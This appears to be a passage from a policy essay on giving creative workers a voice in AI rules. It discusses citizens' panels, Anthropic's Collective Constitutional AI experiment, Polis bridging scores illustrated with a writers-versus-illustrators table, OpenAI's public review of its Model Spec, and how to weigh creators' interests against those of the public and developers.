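Before the launch, a deliberative panel of about 50 randomly chosen members could have tested the charter by reading a draft, hearing from publishers and from authors who reject AI, and proposing changes. Panels are good at finding terms that people with different views can accept, but they can't consent on behalf of members who weren't chosen. Ireland dealt with this problem in 2018 by putting its citizens' assembly's recommendation on abortion to a referendum. A creators' organisation could likewise have a panel draft the terms and all members vote on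 them.

AI companies have used related methods to write rules for their models. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI with about 1,000 American adults. Participants used Polis, an online tool, to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's, casting more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into written principles and trained a model to follow them. In tests, this model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's own principles, and did about as well at language and mathematics.

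Polis groups people who vote alike, and the researchers favoured statements that drew high agreement in every group. With two groups, a statement's score is roughly the share who agree in one multiplied by the share who agree in the other. Suppose 400 writers form one group and 100 illustrators form the other.

| Statement | Writers who agree | Illustrators who agree | Simple vote | Score across groups |
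|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model should not imitate a living artist by name | 80% | 90% | 82% | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 |
| Developers may train on any work if they pay | 75% | 20% | 64% | 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.15 |

Both statements would win a simple vote. The score across groups shows that writers would be imposing the second on illustrators. Scoring this way protects small professions, but it also excludes statements that divide the groups, which leaves the company free to decide those questions itself. Permission to train would probably be one of those questions.

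In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible chatbot answers and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. OpenAI found that people mostly agreed with the document. Where they did not, it decided which suggested changes to adopt and revised parts of the document.

Creators could be consulted in this way about what models produce. They might discuss whether a chatbot should paraphrase a whole novel, or when it should name the artists behind a style it describes. A random sample of the public would include too few creators. If one adult in 100 earns money from creative work, a sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten. The company would have to recruit several hundred creators separately and compare their answers with the public's. It should also commit in advance to publishing the suggestions it rejects, with reasons. The method does not suit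 decisions about permission to train, because the approval of 82% of a panel can't license the drawings of the other 18%.

### Whose interests count

Readers, researchers, AI users and developers also have to live with these rules. One argument for giving creators' preferences more weight is that creators have more at stake. A reader who loses one feature of a chatbot can use another, while an illustrator who loses most commissions may have to leave the profession. Selhi told the Communications and Digital Committee that the artists she represents earn about £12,500 a year on average, so they have little to fall back on. Creators also made the works, and people do not usually gain a right to something just because most of them want to use it. Readers share some of creators' interests, since they will have less to read if fewer people can afford to write.

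The opposing argument starts from the public purpose of copyright. Copyright expires, and the law allows quotation, criticism and some research without permission, so that others can build on existing work. Creative Commons feared that creators could use preference signals too broadly and prevent art inspired by a genre or answers that draw on large areas of human knowledge. If historians needed permission for every text, they could study only the authors who replied. Strict rules can also help the largest developers. Wolters Kluwer cites a count of more than 79 licensing deals worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, and observes that only companies with plenty of money can take this route.

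Adding up gains and losses does not settle the matter, because one group may bear all the losses. Suppose an image generator is worth £5 a year to each of 20 million users, or £100 million, and costs 100,000 illustrators £500 each, or £50 million. A charge of £3 per user, paid to the illustrators, would raise £60 million and leave each user £2 better off and each illustrator £100 better off. That is a good argument for payment, but payment would not satisfy creators who would refuse at any price.

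How much weight a creator's preference deserves probably depends on the use. A singer's refusal should outweigh almost any listener's wish to hear a clone, because the clone takes over the singer's identity and the listener can play other music. An illustrator's objection has less force against a researcher who analyses a million drawings and publishes only statistics. Commercial models that compete with the people whose work they learned from fall between these cases. Those people have a strong claim to refuse or be paid, but the public can fairly ask that the process for getting permission or paying them not be so slow that only a few companies can afford it.

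Developers know what is technically possible, and their costs affect everyone who uses their products, but their evidence needs checking because they are also asking for the works. When a member of the Communications and Digital Committee passed on developers' complaint that listing every web address in a dataset would be too expensive, Newton-Rex replied that companies already keep those records to train the next model. An auditor with access to one developer's files could find out who is right.
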